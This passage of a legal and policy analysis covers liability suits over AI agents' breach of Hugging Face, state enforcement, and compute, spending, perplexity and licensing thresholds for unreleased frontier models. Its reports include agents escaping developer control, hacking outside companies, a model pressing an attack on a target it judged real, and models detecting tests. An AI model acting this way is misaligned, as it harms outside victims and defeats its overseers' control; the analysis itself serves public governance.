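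For a victim like Hugging Face, damage may be harder to prove than carelessness. American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in. A claim for interference with property is also difficult, because the California Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that such a claim over unwanted electronic access requires damage to a computer or impairment of its functioning. OpenAI's agents took data but reportedly interrupted no services, although Hugging Face could argue that they impaired the servers they ran code on.

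Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for the harm it caused, however careful it had been. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, applies this rule to physical harm from "abnormally dangerous" activities. Such an activity must be uncommon and pose a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting is the usual example. Testing a hacking model with its refusals removed is certainly uncommon. But Anthropic has said that simple checks could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely, which suggests that the activity is dangerous mainly when done carelessly.

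Strict liability for defective products does depend on release. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did not place the software on the market or put it into service, so the directive probably would not cover a research prototype that escaped from a test.

### Computer intrusion without a human intruder

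The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) explains that the human intent requirement is hard to meet when an agent acts autonomously. As of mid-October, prosecutors had filed no criminal charges over OpenAI's incidents.

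A model is not a legal person, so a prosecutor has to prove that someone at the company had the required intent. In Anthropic's tests, staff intended Claude Opus 4.7 to break into a company they believed was fictional. The model concluded that its target was real and carried on, but no employee noticed at the time. A prosecutor would have a much better case against an engineer who saw that the target was real and let the test continue.

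Victims can also sue under the Act, but they usually must have lost at least $5,000. The Act bars suits for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, so a victim could not win under it just by showing that the test environment was badly built. According to Mills, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Act to "AI agent operators".

California's computer-crime law is somewhat easier to use. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes" someone or something else to access one. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under this law in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using data and introducing a "computer contaminant".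 OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". In early October the case was still at the complaint stage.

LASST relies on Civil Code section 1714.46, a state law in force since January 2026 that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law removes one defence but does not prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". For that, LASST needs its further allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control, described in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

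LASST also has to show that it has the right to sue. The computer-crime law lets the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data sue under it, and section 1714.46 refers to harm "to the plaintiff". Hugging Face would meet both conditions more easily, but it did not bring this suit.

### State suits over testing and development

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His suit comes closest to directly testing whether general law covers private development, because it concerns experimental models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition law and on public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger or obstruct a whole community.

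Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards while training and testing its models, and that it used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He also calls its public assurances about secure testing misleading. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

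The penalties could be small, because the unfair-competition law allows at most $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be at most $200,000, though it could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties, and California could obtain one even though the breach fell below SB 53's threshold for incident reports.

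Still, Bonta filed almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach. He alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted letters. If that is true, even a state with a clear legal claim can have trouble finding out what happened inside an AI lab.

Other states have used consumer-protection law. In September Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, as part of a suit it had filed in June over ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion cites several of the agent incidents. The motion was still pending in mid-November. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but the timing does not show that the suit caused the pause.

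Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of them also want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Similar suits would be hard to bring against a developer that sells nothing (case D), since it has no consumers to mislead.

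### The request to freeze frontier development

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- making AI systems that recursively improve themselves;
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
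- deploying advanced AI despite the risk of a catastrophe;
- deploying systems that hack other organisations' computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The first two would cover a model that the company never released. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. They want a judge to stop the companies from further developing products like Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The unfair-competition law offers private plaintiffs only injunctions and the return of money or property, not damages.

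No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and no court had ruled. Meta declined to comment. The companies' likely defences are based on California law.

The companies may first argue that the nonprofits have no right to sue, because a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the nonprofits answer that they had to divert resources from other work. That answer has support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the California Supreme Court accepted such spending as a loss if it served an organisation's existing mission and was separate from the cost of litigation.

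The companies' better defence is that no statute forbids building a very capable model. The plaintiffs' case for a freeze therefore depends heavily on nuisance law, and on a judge's willingness to treat a future danger as a nuisance. Their complaint quotes the executives at length, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Such remarks make it hard for the companies to deny that they foresaw danger, but the remarks concern AI in general and do not show that any particular training run would cause harm.

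The companies could also argue that California chose disclosure over prohibition when it passed SB 53. Under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), a law that clearly permits some conduct protects it from an unfair-competition claim. SB 53 does not clearly permit unsafe development, so the defence is weak under that rule. A judge may still hesitate to use an injunction to decide how an entire industry should develop. An order about how companies isolate and monitor their tests would require much less of the court than a freeze.

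General law can also discourage caution. A suit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Developers that slowed down under a court order would be much safer from such claims than developers that agreed to do so among themselves.

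### Data protection

European data protection authorities can act before anyone is injured. Training a model on personal data counts as processing under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whether or not the developer releases the model. The developer needs a legal basis for the processing. If the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, the developer must assess its impact beforehand. If the developer cannot reduce that risk, it must consult the data protection authority before processing starts.

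In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court over the use of Europeans' posts on the social network X to train the model Grok, and X agreed to suspend this use. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, said in an opinion that regulators could in some cases order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data.

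These powers over training are strong, but they concern people's data, so a regulator could not use them merely because a model was good at hacking or was helping to build its successor. The regulation also does not apply to a developer that has no establishment in the EU, does not serve people there and does not monitor their behaviour.

### What Anthropic had to tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. Anthropic filed such a disclosure, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Infobae reports the filing's figure for code contributions in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). According to the filing, the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

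Anthropic had published similar percentages before, but investors can sue over a material misstatement in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This makes the figure more trustworthy than a remark in an interview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan in the filing as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. This is evidence that the work in case A, in which a model helps to build its successor, is central to Anthropic's business.

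In its S-1 filing, Anthropic also warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Securities law gives the company limited reason to say more, because the law is meant to help investors value shares, and a shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares, however much harm the company does to others.

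The public cannot tell from a high share of AI-written code which model wrote it, what that model had permission to do, or who checked the work. Securities law requires a company to disclose such details only if they matter to investors, and it does not require the company to reduce the risks it describes.

The public also gets this information only if the company chooses to sell shares widely. Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft confidentially on 1 June, almost five months before the public filing. Safe Superintelligence, which has raised its money without offering shares to the public, is barred from lying to its investors but has no comparable duty to publish anything.

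### Deterrence and its limits

Those who think general law is sufficient can point out that it needs no compute threshold and applies to companies of any size. A jury can judge precautions by what developers knew at the time, while a detailed statute may soon be out of date. Lawsuits can also be a serious threat to a company. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) counted about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI by mid-October and argued that damages could bankrupt it.

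But a victim can sue only after learning of the harm and its cause, and some victims of Anthropic's tests learned of the intrusions only from Anthropic. In case A, there may be no outside victim until the successor causes damage, and by then it could be very hard to trace the fault to an older model. Uncertain law also weakens deterrence, and Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open question.

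For the largest harms, the developer cannot pay. Ignoring insurance and punitive damages, its expected liability is roughly:

$$L = p \times q \times \min(H, A)$$

Here *p* is the chance of a disaster, *q* the chance that victims sue successfully, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets. In the earlier example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage gives an expected harm of $100 million. Suppose the developer has $131 billion, the amount Mowshowitz says Anthropic has on hand. Even if victims always won, its expected liability would be only $13.1 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend $50 million to remove the risk.

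Insurance could help with moderate losses but perhaps not with catastrophic ones. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the filing in the Public Citizen case, cites an amended version of Anthropic's registration statement from November. In it, the company said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

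As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. A developer would then pay for a catastrophic risk while it still had the money. This could work well after an incident like the Hugging Face breach, if courts accepted it, but it depends on a smaller accident happening, and someone noticing it, before a catastrophe does.

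## Compute, spending and capability thresholds

A law that applies before release cannot use sales or customer numbers to determine which models it covers. Most legislators have used training compute instead. A developer has to reserve chips and prepare data before a large training run, so it knows in advance roughly how many operations the run will take. The total is also the same whether the company later sells the model or keeps it for internal use.

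The California Legislature requires the officials who review SB 53's definitions to consider whether developers can tell before training that the Act covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first count and less well on the second, since outsiders rarely see what a company's chips are doing. (Monitoring of data centres, covered in "How a regulator can learn what an unreleased model does", might help.)

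### Estimating a training run

For most large language models, a simple approximation gives the compute of the main training run:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The formula counts only active parameters because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter per token: two when the model makes a prediction, and four when the training software works out how to correct it.

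| Training | Operations | EU figure (10^25) | US figure (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 active parameters, 2 × 10^13 tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| 3 × 10^11 active parameters, 2 × 10^13 tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| The smaller model plus 7 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning | 1.06 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks. SB 53 counts the compute used in this stage, so the smaller model crosses the US threshold without any new pre-training. It does so only when the reinforcement learning is about 91% complete, by which time staff may have been using earlier snapshots for weeks.

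A large data centre can reach these thresholds quickly. If a company has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they do 4 × 10^19 a second. They would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in just under three days and reach 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

At $2 per chip per hour, the 29-day run costs about $139 million. California's vetoed SB 1047 used cost as a second test. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recounts that a late amendment limited the bill to models with at least $100 million in compute costs, because critics expected falling prices to bring more and more companies under it. But falling prices can also take a model below a cost threshold. At $1 an hour, the same run would cost $69 million and fall outside the bill, although the model would be just as capable.

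### The figures in each law

*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the American laws and bills agree closely on compute but differ more on money.

| Law or proposal | Compute | Revenue or spending |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 for the presumption of systemic risk | None |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
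| New York and Illinois | 10^26 | A revenue test for the heavier duties |
| Great American AI Act draft | 10^26 | No duties at all below $50 million in revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | 10^26 | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | 10^26 | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
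| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | None for the safety duties |
| China's draft export list | 10^26, or 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models | None |

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the others and the most flexible. The European Commission can raise or lower it, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk based on other evidence, such as the model's capabilities.

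The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. It would also require the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms and hardware into account. These two provisions conflict. Cheaper hardware lets more companies reach the compute threshold of 10^26, which is a reason to raise it, but better algorithms let a company build an equally dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower it, and only Congress could do that.

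When revenue is measured also matters for a private developer about to start selling. A company that had no revenue in 2026 and earns $3 billion in 2027 would become a large developer in California in January 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would check the totals on the first day of each month, so the company could become a large developer within weeks of its launch. Both laws include affiliates' revenue, so a research laboratory inside a large technology group can meet the revenue threshold even if it sells nothing itself.

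China's top-ten test has an advantage over a fixed threshold because it adjusts as frontier models improve. But it works badly for private models, because a developer would have to know how its unreleased model compares with everyone else's, including other companies' unreleased ones.

### Frontier models below 10^26

American legislators may have set their compute threshold too high to capture some of the models they most wanted to cover. In early December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote on X that people overestimate how much compute its models need. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he said most Claude models released in 2026, including models that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations per training run, and in many cases far less.

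SB 53's duties to publish transparency reports, report incidents and summarise the risks of internal use apply only to "frontier models", which the law defines by this compute threshold. If Mythos Preview was below it, none of these duties applied to that model, however dangerous its hacking capabilities were. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could not cover it either. Anthropic might still be a frontier developer because of a larger model, but that would not make its smaller models frontier models.

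The statutory count may be higher than McCandlish's, which may not include reinforcement learning. The statute also counts later modifications, so separate upgrades add up. If a company pre-trains a model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations and then upgrades it three times, using 3 × 10^25 each time, the third upgrade brings the total to 1.26 × 10^26, which is over the threshold even though no single run comes near it.

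Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research showed that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. Supporters of SB 1047 chose that number as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected frontier models to pass any compute threshold within a few years, so that the law would cover too many models. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that it may currently cover too few. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall between the European and American thresholds, so the EU's, which once looked low, now seems better placed.

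Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions so that they still apply to models at the frontier. The legislature would then have to pass any change. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers is already wider than its other rules, since it covers risks from any "foundation model" that a frontier developer has, regardless of compute.

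### What training compute misses

Algorithmic efficiency is the most likely reason a frontier model might need fewer than 10^26 operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations when legislators chose the figure would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. Progress inside the leading companies may now be faster, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests.

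Distillation lets a developer transfer some of one model's ability to another by training the second on the first one's answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a 32-billion-parameter model it had trained on the output of its much larger R1 beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. The smaller model's compute count does not include the compute used to train R1.

The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but this adds little to the total. Suppose a teacher model with 10^12 active parameters generates 10^11 tokens to train a student model. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10^23 operations. If the student's pre-training took 6 × 10^24 operations, the total rises by about 3% and stays below every threshold.

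The teacher model may itself be unreleased. In 2025 Meta announced that it had distilled its public model Llama 4 Maverick partly from Behemoth, a larger model still in training. With Meta's figures of 288 billion active parameters and more than 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives a training compute of about 5.2 × 10^25 operations for Behemoth, above the European threshold but below the American one.

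A company can also improve a finished model's results by using more compute when the model runs. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, works through a problem at length before it answers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that such models reliably do better on many tasks when they have more time. Training compute stays the same however long the model runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel as agents are not necessarily safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

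Developers can take this further with their own models than most customers can. After the 29-day run described above, the company could use its 100,000 chips to run the larger model. Even at a tenth of their training efficiency, the chips would generate about two million tokens a second, enough for 40,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. Using these copies to speed up the company's research could greatly increase the risk from internal use without adding any operations to the legal count.

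Training compute is also hard to count in some cases. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier copy, and a law could count the wasted work or ignore it. If a model keeps learning while people use it, almost all the compute used to run it might count as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that states will adopt different counting rules and that companies will keep their counts just below a threshold, which would force regulators to audit training records without making anyone safer.

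In one example, an unreleased model above the threshold helps to build its successor. The first model discovers a far more efficient design, which lets the successor stay below the threshold. A law could cover the successor because of its origin, but it would then need a rule for designs that people and several models worked out together, and another for the successor's own successors.

### Covering companies by what they spend

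Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating the company. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A legislature could change the amount or count only spending on compute. They wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House's science office.

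They compare AI companies with banks. Inspectors can approve a drug once because its manufacture changes little afterwards, whereas a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a sound financial product risky. A careless AI company can likewise create dangers that have little to do with how much compute any one model uses, for example by letting a rival state steal its training methods or hiring someone who sabotages its security systems. They also imagine a developer using a powerful private model to trade on financial markets, where the danger would depend partly on the staff and other software involved.

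This approach suits unreleased models because the duties can apply before launch. A covered company could report at regular intervals on new capabilities or dangerous behaviour in any model it is training, storing or using. It would also report any major decision likely to increase capability greatly, whether or not it called the result a new model. A law of this kind would mostly not need the elaborate rules that the EU needs to define where one model ends and the next begins.

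A company might split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious because so few developers work at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take the second objection more seriously. If efficient methods spread, companies far below the limit might build models that could help someone make a biological weapon. They admit they have no very good answer for those models, but argue that the largest developers would still need rules of their own. That is reasonable, though efficiency has become a bigger problem since they wrote. At the prices assumed above, seven training runs of 10^26 operations would cost a developer less than $1 billion.

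A developer's spending on AI can be hard to check. A private company need not publish its accounts, and a group such as Google would have to separate spending on general-purpose AI research from spending on search or advertising. Still, tax authorities and auditors know more about examining expenses than most regulators know about examining training records.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider combined tests, such as covering a whole company once it has trained one model using more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 is close to this because it tests both compute and revenue.

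### Capability tests

A law could instead apply to any model that can do something dangerous, such as break into well-defended computers. Executive Order 14409 already uses hacking ability to decide which models its voluntary scheme covers. A capability threshold would cover a dangerous model that is too small and efficient to meet compute or spending thresholds.

Capability thresholds are difficult to apply because someone has to test the model before knowing whether the law covers it. If the developer runs the tests and its duties begin only with a bad result, it has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive perverse, especially while the public depends on developers to discover what their models can do. They add that dangerous abilities are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which results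 should cause alarm.

A two-step rule would reduce the problem. Developers above a compute or spending threshold would have to test their models, and the results would determine what they must do next. Frontier AI frameworks already work somewhat like this, except that each company chooses its own danger levels. The rule would still depend on accurate test results, which are harder to get as models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

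### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that lies between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should therefore compare how well their models predict. The measure is:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

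Here *n* is the number of tokens in a text the model has not seen, and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he did not know what they would be.

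Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed the proposal on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal is therefore a possible industry agreement, and no law yet uses perplexity as a threshold.

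Perplexity has several advantages as a measure for unreleased models. A developer can measure it throughout pre-training and stop at the limit, regardless of what it plans to sell. Perplexity also reflects gains from more efficient algorithms, which a compute count would miss. It avoids the puzzle in case A, because a model gets the same score whether people or another model designed it. Outsiders can also learn something about private models from published scores. OpenAI's published chart included a model it had not released, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's reply included three, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2 on overall capability.

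That reply came on 4 December from Anthropic's chief science officer, who had helped to popularise the compute formula in 2020. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which happens after the measurement. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures for OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's own index of overall capability:

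| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher (worse) than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. OpenAI's perplexity chart supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress over that period came after pre-training. Perplexity would therefore have been a poor threshold in 2024, but scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so it might be a better one now.

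Kaplan also argues that a company could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A developer could train a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

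His third concern is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. The concern is a serious objection to using perplexity alone, but a much weaker one to Pachocki's wording, which includes "other measurements".

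Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because each developer divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77, so the second looks much better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, provided everyone used the same test text.

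Even a fair perplexity score can rank a less accurate model higher. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that this can happen because perplexity also rewards confidence. Suppose two models make a series of choices between two words. The first always gives the right word a probability of 60%, so it is always correct and has a perplexity of 1.67. The second gives the right word a probability of 99% in 95 cases out of 100 and 1% in the other five. It makes more mistakes but has a better (lower) perplexity of 1.27. Such reversals are a reason not to attach legal duties to tiny differences in score, but they matter less in comparisons between models several generations apart.

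Larsen and colleagues worry more that researchers at companies waiting at a limit would keep finding better algorithms without using them in large runs. Capabilities could then jump if the limit rose or a company broke it. They also think existing pre-trained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support a limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and other measures could follow.

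Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly wants at least as much attention given to how much development work AI does and how well people can monitor it. These measures are closer to what people fear from internal deployment. But they have the same problems as capability tests, whereas an auditor with access to the model could recalculate its perplexity.

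### Case D under each test

Suppose a company like Safe Superintelligence spends $600 million a year on AI, trains one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and has no revenue or affiliates.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The model is at 12 times the figure, but the company has placed nothing on the market |
| SB 53, New York and Illinois | A frontier developer, but exempt from the heavier duties |
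| Great American AI Act draft | Not a frontier developer, so exempt even from incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act | A frontier developer, but not "large", because it meets the spending test and fails the revenue test |
| South Korea | Above the compute figure, but not an operator, because it provides nothing |
| $1 billion in yearly spending | Not covered |
| $1 billion in yearly spending or one model above 10^26 | Covered |
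| A perplexity limit | Covered only if the company joins the agreement |

Legislators use revenue tests to spare small companies, but this company can afford to hire a few people to write risk reports. It would spend $1.8 billion on AI over three years, well above the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold. If Congress defined a large developer as one that meets either the revenue test or the spending test, rather than both, the bill's duties on internal use would apply to the company. It could still avoid them by using a more efficient algorithm to train its model with 9 × 10^25 operations, because the Act applies its compute test first and the Under Secretary could not lower that threshold.

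## Licensing and approval before training, internal use or release

A licensing rule forbids an activity until an authority approves it. Most frontier AI laws instead let the developers they cover start work and report on it. California, New York, Illinois, the EU and South Korea do not require approval before a company trains a frontier model or lets its own staff use one.

### What separates a licence from other rules

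The simplest test is who has to act before the activity may start.

| Rule | Who must act first | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | At most the developer, by publishing a document | The activity goes ahead |
| Registration | The developer, by filing its details | The activity goes ahead |
| Audit | Usually nobody, because the auditor checks afterwards | The activity goes ahead |
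| Emergency power | Nobody | The activity goes ahead |
| Licence | An official, by approving | The activity does not start |

New York's compulsory disclosure statement is a registration, because no official has to judge whether the model is safe, though it sounds like a licence. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials would then know about the work in case A, in which a model helps to build its successor, but companies would not need their approval.

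Most of the argument about licensing is about the last column. When officials are slow or short of staff, a developer waiting for a licence loses weeks or months, while one under a disclosure law loses no time.

### Company, training run, internal use or release

A company licence would work like a banking licence. Officials would examine the company's security, staff and procedures, attach conditions, and withdraw the licence if the company broke them. The licence would cover every model the company built, although officials would not have seen most of them when they granted it.

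A licence for a training run would be based on a plan, because the model does not exist yet. A licence for internal use would come next, once the model can be tested but before it gets access to the company's code and computers, and a release licence would come last.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) proposes a licensing scheme that starts before training, with the data centre. In Smith's example, Microsoft needs a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI needs one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Internal use can begin after training and before release, so the scheme would cover it only if the conditions of the training licence continued after training.

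| Licence | A: model builds its successor | B: model escapes during a test | C: vetted partners only | D: developer sells nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes | Yes, through conditions on testing | Yes | Yes, unless the law requires revenue |
| Training run | Yes, but before anyone can test the model | Only if the conditions also cover testing | Yes, at the training stage | Yes |
| Internal use above a capability level | Yes | Only if testing counts as use | Covers the developer's use, not the partners' | Yes, once staff use the model |
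| Release | No | No | Yes, if limited access counts | No |

A company licence has the broadest coverage in this table because officials approve the developer rather than each model. Unless the licence conditions prevented it, a licensed developer could finish a model far more capable than anything officials had in mind and start using it the same day.

### From the first proposals to 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, set out the case in detail two months later. It proposed requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly also to develop one.

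The paper already contained most of the arguments for covering private models. Thieves could steal a model before its launch. Developers use models internally and give them to paid testers before release, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A release licence would also not cover a company that never releases its model and instead uses it to create intellectual property that it sells in some other form.

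Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. They first wanted evidence of possible large-scale harm and signs that other kinds of regulation were inadequate. They also cited a survey of 51 experts in which 94% agreed that companies building general AI should assess the risks before training. That result doesn't show whether the experts also wanted an official to approve the assessment.

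In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a law, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). It would have required developers of "sophisticated" general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a company would have needed programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could have audited applicants, and its staff would have had to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The licence would have applied mainly to the company, and the outline did not say whether each new model needed approval.

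Two years later the same senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require approval of the product. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), developers could not deploy a model to consumers until it met the bill's safety criteria.

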